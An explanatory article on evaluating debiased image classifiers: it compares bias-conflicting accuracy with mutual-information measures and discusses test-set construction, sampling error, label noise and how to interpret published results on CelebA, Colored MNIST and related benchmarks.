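# Measuring whether a classifier has been debiased: bias-conflicting accuracy and mutual information with the protected attribute

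## The problem and the two kinds of measurement

Debiasing means training a classifier so that its predictions do not depend on some attribute, such as a person's sex, race or age, that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data. Researchers judge debiasing methods by the classifier's accuracy on test examples where the attribute points to the wrong answer, and by an estimate of how much information about the attribute remains inside the classifier. These measure different things, so a classifier can score well on one and poorly on the other.

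A standard example is predicting whether a person is blond from a photograph in CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023) report in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* that about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. The definition of blond hair doesn't depend on sex. But the odds of being blond are more than ten times higher for women in CelebA than for men, so a classifier can reduce its average error by requiring clearer evidence of blondness in a man's photograph than in a woman's.

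Ordinary test accuracy barely registers this. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on CelebA's 162,770 training photographs, of which only 1,387 show blond men. The network got 94.8% of the test photographs right. When they split the test photographs into four groups by sex and hair colour, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, report a still wider gap for the same architecture, 95.83% on average against 30.6%. Their count of the test photographs explains how such numbers can coexist: 180 blond men among 19,962 people. A classifier that got every one of those men wrong would lose 0.9 of a percentage point. (Calling everybody non-blond would already score about 87%.)

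### The terms

The photograph is the input, X, and hair colour is the target label, Y. Sex is the protected attribute, A, which the prediction should not depend on. Li and colleagues trace the term "protected attribute" to sociology, where it refers to attributes that must not influence decisions, such as race in loan approvals. The association between sex and blond hair is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but does not define the class and may not hold elsewhere.

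*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens inside the network. A long series of layers turns the image into a list of numbers, the representation Z. The last layer computes the prediction, Ŷ, from a weighted sum of those numbers, and has no access to the image except through Z. A baseline is such a network trained without debiasing, and a debiasing method has to beat it.

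*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) gives the definitions that most of this literature uses for individual examples. An example is bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the attribute classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule gets it wrong. In CelebA, the rule would be that women are blond and men are not, so blond women and non-blond men are bias-aligned, while non-blond women and blond men are bias-conflicting. Bias-conflicting examples can be common. Non-blond women are the largest group in the CelebA test photographs, and the rule would be right for only about half of the people in them. Blond men are both bias-conflicting and rare.

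A spurious correlation in the training data does not always produce a biased classifier. Nam and colleagues showed this with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own usual colour. In 99% of the training images, the digit had its usual colour, while in the test images colour and digit were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.34%, against 96.41% for the same network trained on data without the correlation. They then trained a network to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading attribute, and it scored 99.97%. The correlation was just as strong, but colour is easier to learn than shape, so the network did not rely on the digit. Bias therefore has to be measured in the trained network, because the strength of the correlation in the training data is not enough to predict it.

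### Entropy and mutual information

The second kind of measurement needs a little information theory. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. For a label Y it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible labels. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A fair binary attribute, one that splits the population half and half, has entropy ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the most a binary quantity can have. A quantity whose value is certain has entropy 0.

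Conditional entropy, H(Y|A), is the uncertainty about Y that is left, on average, once A is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A).

Take an invented population of 100 people:

| | Blond | Not blond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Men | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Half of them are blond, so H(Y) is 0.69 nats. The split is 80 to 20 among the women and 20 to 80 among the men, so the entropy within each group is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats. H(Y|A) is therefore 0.50, and I(Y;A) is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats. The measure is symmetric, so hair colour also gives 0.19 nats of information about sex. If all 50 women were blond and none of the men were, H(Y|A) would be 0 and the mutual information would be at its maximum of 0.69. If there were 25 people in each combination of sex and hair colour, knowing someone's sex would not help predict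 their hair colour, and the mutual information would be 0.

Li and colleagues measure bias strength with H(Y|A), where a lower value means stronger bias. For CelebA's training photographs they get 0.36 nats. Most of the gap between 0.36 and 0.69, the maximum for a binary label, comes from the rarity of blond hair. About 15% of the photographs show blond people, so H(Y) is only about 0.42 nats, and conditioning on sex lowers it by roughly 0.06.

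In debiasing, the quantity of interest is I(Z;A), the information that the representation Z holds about the attribute A. If Z were a single on/off value, on for 40 of the 50 women and 10 of the 50 men, the table above would apply unchanged and I(Z;A) would be 0.19 nats. A real representation is a long list of continuous numbers, so researchers can't calculate I(Z;A) from a table of counts. They train another network to estimate it instead.

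The data processing inequality states that no calculation on a quantity can add information about something else. The last layer computes Ŷ from Z alone, so Ŷ can carry at most as much information about sex as Z does. If Z carries none, women and men must receive each prediction at the same rate, as *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) explains. This is the reason to debias the representation. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a biased network as one whose predictions share a lot of information with the attribute, but its training method minimises the information about the attribute in the features, because the last layer receives only the features.

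The inequality gives only an upper limit on the information the prediction carries about sex, so the prediction may carry none even when I(Z;A) is large.

### Containing an attribute and using it

Whether the prediction depends on the attribute is a separate question from whether the representation Z contains it. The first is about reliance, meaning how much the prediction would change if the attribute changed and everything else stayed fixed. The second is about whether someone could recover the attribute from Z, even if the last layer doesn't use it.

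A perfect hair classifier can carry information about sex without relying on it. It would call 24% of the women in CelebA blond and 2% of the men, matching the true labels, so its predictions would carry as much information about sex as the labels do, about 0.06 nats. By the data processing inequality, its representation must hold at least that much. Parikh and colleagues likewise point out that a model can ignore every change in A and still produce predictions that correlate with A, as long as the labels do. They add that how well the attribute can be decoded depends on the evaluation data as well as on the model.

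Glocker and colleagues give a geometric example using points that differ in colour and shape. In one of their scenarios, both tasks need the same two features but combine them differently. For example, the last layer might add the features to predict colour, while someone else could subtract them to recover shape. The features then contain all the information about shape, but the colour prediction doesn't use it.

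This happens in trained networks too. Researchers usually check for it with a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict the attribute from a frozen representation. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences 82.79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.93% for a probe on a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, since in a related comparison, starting from random vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.48% to 61.40%. The CelebA networks of Sagawa and colleagues and of Nam and colleagues also start from pretrained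 weights, so some of their information about sex may likewise come from pretraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes more generally that a successful probe is evidence that a network contains information, but doesn't settle whether the network uses it.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines a protected attribute, the patient's sex, in six image models' frozen representations of 230,697 chest X-rays. Probes predicted sex from these representations with an AUROC of 0.942. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is guessing.) The team then subtracted from each representation the part that a linear formula could predict from sex, and retrained the classifiers that detect disease.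 The classifiers' AUROC fell by less than 0.001. Probes predicted heart failure less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUROC by 0.018.

This is good evidence that how easily sex can be recovered is a poor guide to whether a disease classifier uses it, but the evidence has two limits. The subtraction removed only the linear signal, and a small neural network could still recover sex from what was left, at 0.97. The team also retrained the disease classifiers after the removal, so the tiny drop shows that they could do without the linear signal, but not quite that the original classifiers gave it no weight.

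Zero mutual information guarantees that a classifier's predictions are statistically independent of sex, but the classifier may still use sex to make them. If a debiasing method drove I(Z;A) to zero on CelebA, the network would have to label equal shares of women and men as blond, although the true shares are 24% and 2%. It could only do that by applying different standards to the two sexes, failing to label some blond women as blond or labeling some dark-haired men as blond. Parikh and colleagues point out that forcing independence can require a model to treat similar people from different groups differently.

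Accuracy on bias-conflicting examples addresses the first question, whether the prediction depends on the attribute. Researchers take a test set in which every combination of label and attribute is equally common and score the conflicting half. A classifier that used only sex would get all of that half wrong. If a classifier ignored sex, any lower accuracy there than on the aligned half would have some other cause. The test is indirect because it compares photographs of different people, who may differ in other ways, rather than changing only the person's sex in the same photograph. Mutual information addresses the second question, what the representation contains. It bears on the first only as an upper limit, because the data processing inequality implies that the prediction can't contain more information about the attribute than the representation does.

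### The test beds

Six datasets recur in this work. In some of them, the "protected" attribute is a harmless stand-in such as colour, which lets experimenters set how strongly it correlates with the label.

| Test bed | Input X | Target Y | Attribute A | Correlation in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digits with added colour | Digit | Colour | Each digit has its own usual colour |
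| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of ten kinds of object, with an effect such as fog, frost or pixelation | Kind of object | Type of effect | Each kind of object has its own usual effect |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities' faces | Blond or not | Sex | Most blond people are women |
| BFFHQ | Faces from the Flickr-Faces-HQ collection | Young or old | Sex | Most young faces are women's, most old faces men's |
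| Waterbirds | Birds pasted onto new backgrounds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 95% of each kind are on the matching background |
| Adult | US census records | High or low income | Sex | Most high earners are men |

The different versions of Colored MNIST are not interchangeable. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim and colleagues gave each training image a colour drawn from around the average colour for its digit, and controlled the bias by varying the spread of those colours. Nam and colleagues instead fixed the share of bias-aligned images, at values from 95% to 99.5%. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from two existing photograph collections. It has only 4,795 training images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land.

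Waterbirds and CelebA are both still in use, for instance in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that some of CelebA's labels are inconsistent or even wrong. The test set has 180 blond men, so a single wrong label changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

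## Building the unbiased and bias-conflicting test sets

Building a test set in which every combination of label and attribute is equally common, as Nam and colleagues require, takes four steps:

1. Label the attribute A on every test example. (The target Y already has a label.)
2. Cross A with Y, so that every example falls into one cell of a grid.
3. Equalise the cells, usually by cutting each one down to the size of the smallest. This gives the unbiased test set.
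4. Drop the cells where a rule that reads only the attribute would be right. The rest is the bias-conflicting test set.

Even a debiasing method that never sees attribute labels in training, such as the one Nam and colleagues propose, needs them for step 1.

With two classes and two attribute values, the grid has four cells. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on making classifiers robust to spurious correlations, gives the counts for CelebA's 19,962 test photographs:

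| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 2,480 (aligned) | 180 (conflicting) |
| Not blond | 9,767 (conflicting) | 7,535 (aligned) |

Because there are only 180 blond men, each of the four cells is limited to 180 photographs. The unbiased set therefore has 720 photographs, and the two conflicting cells have 360. Li and colleagues use sets of these sizes, which leaves about 96% of the test photographs unused. Their unbiased set for Adult, the census data, is larger, with 7,076 records, or 1,769 per cell. The conflicting half (high-earning women and low-earning men) has 3,538.

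Ten classes make a very different grid. In Colored MNIST each digit has its own usual colour, so only the diagonal is aligned:

| | Colour of 0 | Colour of 1 | Colour of 2 | … | Colour of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | aligned | conflicting | conflicting | … | conflicting |
| Digit 1 | conflicting | aligned | conflicting | … | conflicting |
| Digit 2 | conflicting | conflicting | aligned | … | conflicting |
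| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Digit 9 | conflicting | conflicting | conflicting | … | aligned |

Of the 100 digit-colour cells, 90 are bias-conflicting. The experimenters add the colour themselves, so they don't have to label or discard any images. Li and colleagues give each of the 10,000 test digits a random colour, which puts roughly 100 images in each cell.

Step 1 is hardest when nobody has recorded the attribute. Nam and colleagues had this problem with a collection of action photographs in which each action has a typical setting, such as a rock wall for climbing. They had crowd workers answer yes-or-no questions about what each picture showed. Pictures with the typical setting went into the training set, and the other 654 became the evaluation set. This set only approximates a bias-conflicting set, and its classes are unequal, with 159 pictures of diving and 42 of fishing.

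### Reporting only the conflicting images

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) built BFFHQ, the set of young and old faces, for *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* and reported accuracy only on its bias-conflicting images. Half of an unbiased set is bias-aligned, made up of young women and old men, and a classifier that has learned only sex gets all of these images right. Lee and colleagues thought that this inflated the accuracy, so they left the aligned images out.

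For Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 they kept the full unbiased set, which makes sense because only a tenth of its images are aligned. But their main table puts both kinds of score in the same column, so a reader who compares BFFHQ with the other datasets is comparing different quantities. Leaving out the aligned images also hides overcorrection. A classifier that labeled every woman old and every man young would score 100% on BFFHQ's conflicting images.

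### Discarding images or averaging over cells

When the cells are equal in size, overall accuracy is the average of the cell accuracies. So one can skip step 3, calculate each cell's accuracy from all of its images, and average the four results, which avoids discarding 96% of CelebA's test photographs. Nam and colleagues do this on CelebA, using the 19,867 photographs of the official validation split as their test set. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) calls the result balanced accuracy. Bias-conflicting accuracy is the average over the conflicting cells only.

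The average has to run over cells and not over photographs, or the blond men would hardly count.

Discarding and averaging aim at the same number, but averaging hits it more precisely. If there are m cells, and cell c has n_c images and accuracy p_c, the variance of the average is

(1/m²) Σ p_c(1 − p_c)/n_c.

Discarding sets every n_c to 180, the number of blond men, whereas averaging keeps the other three cells at full size. If accuracy is similar in all four cells, the averaged figure is as precise as one from an equalised set of about 2,600 photographs, compared with the 720 that discarding leaves. For the conflicting cells alone the gain is smaller, equivalent to about 700 photographs instead of 360, because the 180 blond men still carry half the weight.

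Discarding also makes the test set depend on an arbitrary choice, because two teams can keep different subsets of 180 from the 9,767 non-blond women.

### Sampling error

A set of 360 photographs is small enough for chance to matter a good deal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. If a classifier gets a share p of n items right, the standard error is

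SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and the 95% interval runs from p − 1.96 SE to p + 1.96 SE.

When Li and colleagues trained their CelebA baseline without any conflicting photographs, it got 33.89% of the 360 test photographs right. The standard error is √(0.34 × 0.66/360), or 2.5 percentage points, so the interval is about 5 points either way, from 29% to 39%. At the same accuracy, Adult's 3,538 records would give a margin of 1.6 points. Yazdan Parast and colleagues sample only 100 test photographs per cell in one of their CelebA experiments, so an accuracy of 50% in a single cell has a margin of 10 points.

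The published figure for the baseline, 33.89 ± 0.45, looks far more precise because the 0.45 leaves out variation from the choice of test photographs. It is one standard deviation over five training runs, all scored on the same 360 photographs, so it shows how much the score would change if the network were retrained, but not how much it would change with a different 360 photographs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this second kind of variation data noise and points out that repeated runs on a fixed test set cannot reveal it. The paper is about language models, but the statistics are the same.

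The plus-or-minus figures reported with these scores are easy to misread because they can leave out the error from using a finite test set. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes its figures as 95% confidence intervals but calculates them only from the spread over training runs (five for CelebA). Lee and colleagues report 63.87 ± 0.31 for their method on BFFHQ after three runs, but the sampling margin would be about 3 points even if all 1,000 of BFFHQ's test images counted towards that score.

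For CelebA, 5 points is probably too optimistic as well, because the formula assumes that the photographs are independent. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) report in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that the dataset shows only 10,177 people, with about 20 photographs each. The 180 photographs of blond men therefore probably show far fewer than 180 men, and a classifier that gets one photograph of a man wrong is likely to get his others wrong too. To account for this, Miller groups related items into clusters when calculating the standard error. Doing so tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage.

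### Comparing two classifiers on the same images

Usually the question is whether a debiased classifier beats the baseline, and here the margin can be much narrower, provided that both classifiers face the same images. Some photographs are hard for everybody. If the draw happens to include many of them, both scores fall together and the difference between them barely moves. In symbols, with S₁ and S₂ for the two classifiers' scores on an image (1 for right, 0 for wrong),

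Var(S₁ − S₂) = Var(S₁) + Var(S₂) − 2 Cov(S₁, S₂).

An unpaired comparison ignores the last term.

Suppose a baseline gets 122 of 360 photographs right and a debiased classifier gets 137 right, a gain of 4.2 points. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the margin of error on the gain is 7 points, so the gain could easily be chance. But both classifiers were tested on the same photographs, so we can pair their results. If the debiased classifier got 25 photographs right that the baseline missed, and missed 10 that the baseline got right, the paired margin is 3.2 points and the gain is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If those counts were 65 and 50, the gain would be the same, but the paired margin would be 5.8 points and the gain would not be significant.

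So the answer depends on how often the two classifiers disagree, which readers can't work out from a table of mean accuracies. Miller recommends publishing the paired differences and their standard errors. For a test set of 360 images, this would add very few numbers.

Pairing treats the two trained networks as fixed, so variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. Averaging each image's score over several runs before comparing the networks reduces this uncertainty. Wang combined pairing with averaging over repeated answers to compare two language models on a test of 164 programming problems, and the smallest difference the test could detect fell from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

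### Wrong labels

All of this assumes that the images are in the right cells. Wu and colleagues note that CelebA's creators disclosed only that a professional labelling company had supplied the attribute values. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, add that the "Male" label records how a person looked to the annotator, and that there is little documentation of how annotators settled ambiguous cases. The label does not record biological sex or how the person identifies.

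Wu and colleagues had two people label 1,000 of the photographs independently. The two disagreed about whether the person had blond hair in 101 photographs and about whether the person was male in 23. In a separate check of CelebA's own labels, 4.2% of the "male" labels were wrong, compared with 0.18% of the "not male" labels.

Even a 4.2% error rate in the "male" label can put many mislabeled photographs in the rarest cell. The test split has 7,715 photographs labeled "male", and at that rate about 320 of them show women. If those women were blond as often as the other women in the split, about one in five, then about 65 of the 180 "blond men" would be women. The true number is probably lower, since long blond hair would make an annotator more likely to label someone a woman. The 4.2% is also only an estimate, based on 21 errors in 500 photographs. Each such photograph is a bias-aligned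 image in a bias-conflicting cell, so a classifier that relies on sex gets it right and looks less biased than it is.

Errors in the hair label can instead lower the measured accuracy. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports that some of the test photographs one CelebA model got wrong show blond people labelled "not blond". A blond woman with this label belongs in the aligned cell but is counted in the conflicting one, and a classifier that correctly calls her blond is marked wrong. A classifier that always judged hair colour correctly would therefore score below 100%.

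### Cells with almost no real examples

Even with perfect labels, a test group can be too small to measure accuracy precisely. Li and colleagues count 234 men with heavy makeup among the 84,434 men in CelebA, while 66% of the women wear it. Nam and colleagues use heavy makeup as a second target. If those 234 men are spread evenly over the dataset, about 23 of them are in the split that Nam and colleagues test on, and their accuracy makes up half of the bias-conflicting accuracy. The sampling margin is then around 10 points, however many women without makeup the split contains. The two debiasing methods that Nam and colleagues compare on this task score 45.48% and 50.24%. That difference is smaller than the margin, so a paired comparison is needed before concluding much from it.

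Some cells contain even fewer images. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, reports that 99.96% of the people with a moustache in CelebA are men. The test split has 772 photographs with the moustache label, so one would expect less than one woman among them, which is too few to balance the test set by gender. Any woman who does appear may well be mislabelled, since Wu and colleagues found that 9.6% of the moustache labels were wrong.

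Generating the missing images can introduce a new bias, as Qraitem and colleagues show for training data. Suppose a dataset has few landbirds on water, and someone adds synthetic ones until all four combinations of bird and background are equally common. The background alone no longer predicts the bird. But a synthetic image with water in it now nearly always shows a landbird, while a real one usually shows a waterbird. Image generators leave detectable traces, so a network may be able to tell synthetic images from real ones and use that together with the background to predict the bird. Qraitem and colleagues prove that no choice of synthetic additions avoids this, because the real images keep their original correlation.

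If a test set's conflicting cells are synthetic and its aligned cells are real, a drop in accuracy between them may come from traces of editing rather than the attribute. A classifier trained on data with the same kind of synthetic images could also recognise them and score too well. It is safer to edit every cell in the same way, although this makes all the images artificial. Colored MNIST colours every digit, and Waterbirds pastes every bird onto a new background.

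### Attributes with many or continuous values

A grid requires discrete values, but age is continuous. For a diabetes dataset in which age is the attribute, Li and colleagues separate young from old at about 30. In BFFHQ, age is the target, and Lee and colleagues count people aged 10 to 29 as young and people aged 40 to 59 as old. Accuracy on BFFHQ therefore doesn't cover people in their thirties, who are presumably the hardest to classify.

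Making the cells equal in size doesn't remove a correlation between age and diabetes within an age band. If the diabetics over 30 in a test set average 55 years of age and the non-diabetics over 30 average 40, age still predicts diabetes, and a classifier that relies on age will still score better for it. Narrower age bands reduce the problem but leave fewer records in each cell. The diabetes dataset has 768 records, so ten age bands crossed with two diagnoses would leave an average of 38 per cell before any equalising.

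Using more age bands also makes it unclear which cells conflict. In Nam and colleagues' artificial datasets, each class is paired with its own attribute value, so every other combination conflicts. Ten age bands and two diagnoses can't be paired this way, and a band where diabetes is as common as in the whole dataset is neither aligned nor conflicting. Balanced accuracy and worst-group accuracy avoid this problem because they use the cells without classifying them as aligned or conflicting.

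## Reading the accuracy figures

Sorting a test set by label and attribute gives a classifier one accuracy per cell: 100 of them for Colored MNIST and four for CelebA. Papers publish summaries of these numbers. If Acc(g) is the share of examples in cell g that the classifier gets right, the usual summaries are:

| Figure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Unbiased accuracy | (1/m) Σ Acc(g), over all m cells |
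| Bias-conflicting accuracy | (1/m_c) Σ Acc(g), over the m_c conflicting cells |
| Worst-group accuracy | min Acc(g), over all cells |
| Gap | aligned accuracy − bias-conflicting accuracy |

Aligned accuracy is the same kind of average, taken over the aligned cells. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) calls the gap between aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy the majority/minority difference, and treats a large gap as a sign that the classifier relies heavily on the attribute.

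A single network's accuracy figures can differ widely. In *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, Seo, Lee and Han (2022) trained a baseline to recognise hair colour in CelebA. It classified 95.1% of the test photographs correctly, but its unbiased accuracy, the mean over the four groups, was 84.1%, and its worst-group accuracy was 53.2%. The other three groups must therefore average 94.4%, so nearly all of the gap between overall and unbiased accuracy comes from one group.

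Definitions vary a little. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for comparing debiasing methods, defines bias-conflicting accuracy over all the conflicting examples pooled. Pooling makes no difference when the cells are the same size, but on the full CelebA test split non-blond women make up 98% of the pool.

### Working out aligned accuracy

Many papers publish unbiased and conflicting accuracy but leave out aligned accuracy, which readers can usually work out for themselves. Suppose there are K classes and each has its own attribute value, as in Colored MNIST. The grid then has K² cells, of which K are aligned and K(K − 1) are conflicting. Unbiased accuracy is the average over all of them:

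unbiased = [K × aligned + K(K − 1) × conflicting] / K²
= (1/K) × aligned + ((K − 1)/K) × conflicting.

Rearranging gives

aligned = K × unbiased − (K − 1) × conflicting,

and the gap is K × (unbiased − conflicting). With ten classes, a difference of one point between the two published figures means a gap of ten points.

Nam and colleagues compared their method, Learning from Failure (LfF), with Group DRO and REPAIR on Colored MNIST. LfF trains one network to be as biased as possible and a second with more weight on the images that are hard for the first. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. REPAIR reweights the training images to weaken the link between colour and digit.

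| Aligned share of training images | Method | Unbiased | Conflicting | Aligned (calculated) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Baseline | 77.63 | 75.17 | 99.8 | 24.6 |
| 95% | LfF | 85.39 | 85.77 | 82.0 | −3.8 |
| 99.5% | Baseline | 35.34 | 28.15 | 100.0 | 71.9 |
| 99.5% | LfF | 63.39 | 63.49 | 62.5 | −1.0 |
| 99.5% | Group DRO | 59.67 | 57.07 | 83.1 | 26.0 |
| 99.5% | REPAIR | 56.40 | 57.27 | 48.6 | −8.7 |

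The calculation seems sound for the baseline, since Nam and colleagues also plot its accuracy during training and describe it as easily reaching 100% on aligned images. (The exact result at 99.5% is 100.05, which is within rounding error.)

With 99.5% of training images aligned, LfF almost closed the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy, and aligned accuracy fell by more than a third. Some fall was inevitable, because the baseline scored 100% on aligned images by using colour. But a network trained on data without the correlation gets 96.41% of the digits right, so ignoring colour need not reduce accuracy nearly this much. LfF's network seems to have stopped relying on colour without becoming very good at recognising digits, probably because LfF depends on the conflicting images, and only 300 of the 60,000 training images were conflicting. With 95% aligned, there were 3,000, and accuracy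 was above 80% on both aligned and conflicting images.

More recent results suggest that the trade-off isn't fixed. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) started with only aligned Colored MNIST training images and used an image-editing model to add conflicting ones. The trained network scored 96.62% on aligned images and 91.28% on conflicting ones, but it benefited from what the editing model had learned from other data.

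The importance of the lost aligned accuracy depends on where the classifier will be used. If 99.5% of the examples it met had the usual colour for their class, as in the training data, the baseline would be right about 99.6% of the time and LfF's network about 62.5%. Unbiased accuracy ranks LfF's network higher because it gives rare combinations of class and colour the same weight as common ones.

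For hair colour on CelebA, LfF closed most of the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy. Conflicting accuracy rose by almost 29 points, from 52.52% for the baseline to 81.24%, while aligned accuracy fell by less than one point, from 88.0% to 87.2%. The aligned figures are calculated from the unbiased accuracies, which were 70.25% for the baseline and 84.24% for LfF. With two classes, aligned accuracy is twice the unbiased accuracy minus the conflicting accuracy.

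The same arithmetic can expose errors, because aligned accuracy has to lie between 0 and 100%. Every pair of figures in Nam and colleagues' main tables gives a value in that range, allowing for rounding, but some pairs in their appendix don't. At the lowest of four difficulty settings, LfF's 75.91% unbiased and 68.03% conflicting accuracy on Colored MNIST would require an aligned accuracy of 147%, and the baseline's figures on Corrupted CIFAR-10 would require −44%. Either somebody copied a number wrongly or the paired figures come from different networks or test sets.

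### Scores at and below chance

Compare a classifier that reads only the attribute with two that have learned nothing at all:

| Classifier | Aligned | Conflicting | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the attribute | 100% | 0% | 1/K |
| Guesses at random | 1/K | 1/K | 1/K |
| Always names the same class | 1/K | 1/K | 1/K |

Unbiased accuracy can't distinguish these. *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025) reports an unbiased accuracy of 10.0% for one method on BiasedMNIST, another coloured-digit dataset, when the correlation in training was 99.99%. With ten digits, that score is consistent with all three rows. The network was almost certainly using colour, given the correlation, but the score alone doesn't establish that.

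Conflicting accuracy does separate them. When Seo, Park and colleagues trained a baseline on Colored MNIST with no conflicting images, it scored 99.96% on aligned test images and 0.56% on conflicting ones. Its unbiased accuracy would be 10.5%, close to a guesser's, but a guesser would get 10% of the conflicting images right. (The paper's own average for this network is 50.26%, because it averages the two halves instead of the 100 cells. Readers should check which average a paper uses before comparing it with anything.)

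A conflicting accuracy below 1/K is therefore a sign of reliance on the protected attribute, provided that aligned accuracy is above 1/K. A classifier with no information can match chance, but to score well below chance on conflicting images and above it on aligned ones, it needs something that points to the wrong answer on the conflicting images. On BFFHQ, where chance is 50%, Seo, Park and colleagues report 37.96% on conflicting faces and 99.32% on aligned ones for a baseline trained without conflicting examples. Nam and colleagues' baseline for predicting heavy makeup in CelebA scored 33.75% on conflicting photographs, low enough to count as below chance even with so few men wearing heavy makeup in the test set.

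Scoring above chance on bias-conflicting images is only weak evidence that a classifier is unbiased. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 99% aligned training images, the baseline scored 14.24% on conflicting images, a little better than guessing. Its calculated accuracy on aligned images was 99.0%, about 85 points higher.

A debiasing method does not always reduce the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy. Nam and colleagues tested HEX, a method for removing texture information, on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 95% aligned training images. HEX had a conflicting accuracy of 14.09%, compared with 39.42% for the baseline, and a gap of 76 points, compared with 58.

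A gap of zero can also mean that the classifier is useless, since a model that guesses at random or always predicts the same class has no gap. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) notes that fairness measures comparing error rates between groups also fall to zero when a model puts every example in one class. These measures therefore need to be reported with accuracy.

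### Separating reliance from skill

Conflicting accuracy can be low because the classifier follows the attribute or because it is bad at the task. A simple mixture model pulls these apart. Suppose that on a share r of the images, the classifier predicts whatever class the attribute suggests, and on the rest it is right with probability c. Following the attribute gives the right answer on aligned images and the wrong one on conflicting images, so

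aligned = r + (1 − r)c
conflicting = (1 − r)c.

Accuracy on bias-aligned images minus accuracy on bias-conflicting images estimates r, the share of predictions that follow the protected attribute. Conflicting accuracy alone depends on both r and c, the accuracy of the remaining predictions. For example, a classifier that follows the attribute half the time and is otherwise right 90% of the time scores 45% on conflicting images, the same as one that never follows the attribute and is right 45% of the time.

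The Colored MNIST results at 99.5% come close to this case. Group DRO and REPAIR have almost the same conflicting accuracy, 57.07% and 57.27%. But Group DRO has a gap of 26 points, so under this model its network still relies on colour for about a quarter of the images and recognises the digit in the rest with 77% accuracy (c). REPAIR's network has no positive gap and is worse at recognising digits.

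The model assumes that r and c are the same for aligned and conflicting images. This is plausible for Colored MNIST, where the experimenters choose the colours, and the digits in the two halves are otherwise alike. It is less plausible for photographs. If the photographs of blond men in CelebA are darker or more often mislabelled than the rest, c will be lower on the conflicting half, and the accuracies will differ even if the classifier ignores sex.

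Even when the gap is a fair estimate of r, c does not measure the network's general skill. For the baseline on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 95%, r is 0.58 and c is 94%. But a network that Nam and colleagues trained on data without the correlation classified only 80.00% of the test images correctly, and a biased network is unlikely to recognise objects better than that one. The biased network probably relies on the corruption when the object is hard to make out, so c is its accuracy on the easier images that remain. We should therefore not expect it to reach 94% on all images if it stopped relying on the corruption.

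Psychologists have a similar tool, the process dissociation procedure. *Attention, memory and consciousness* describes it as comparing a condition where two mental processes favour the same response with one where they favour opposite responses, on the assumption that the two processes are independent. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation* uses a version in which the automatic process affects the response only when the intended one fails.

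The gap is the same whether the network uses colour or the digit first. In the Colored MNIST baseline at 99.5%, if the network uses colour first, it follows colour on 72% of the images and reads the digit perfectly on the other 28%. If it uses the digit first, it recognises the digit on 28% of the images and uses colour for the rest. Both accounts fit the two accuracies exactly, and in both, colour decides 72% of the predictions.

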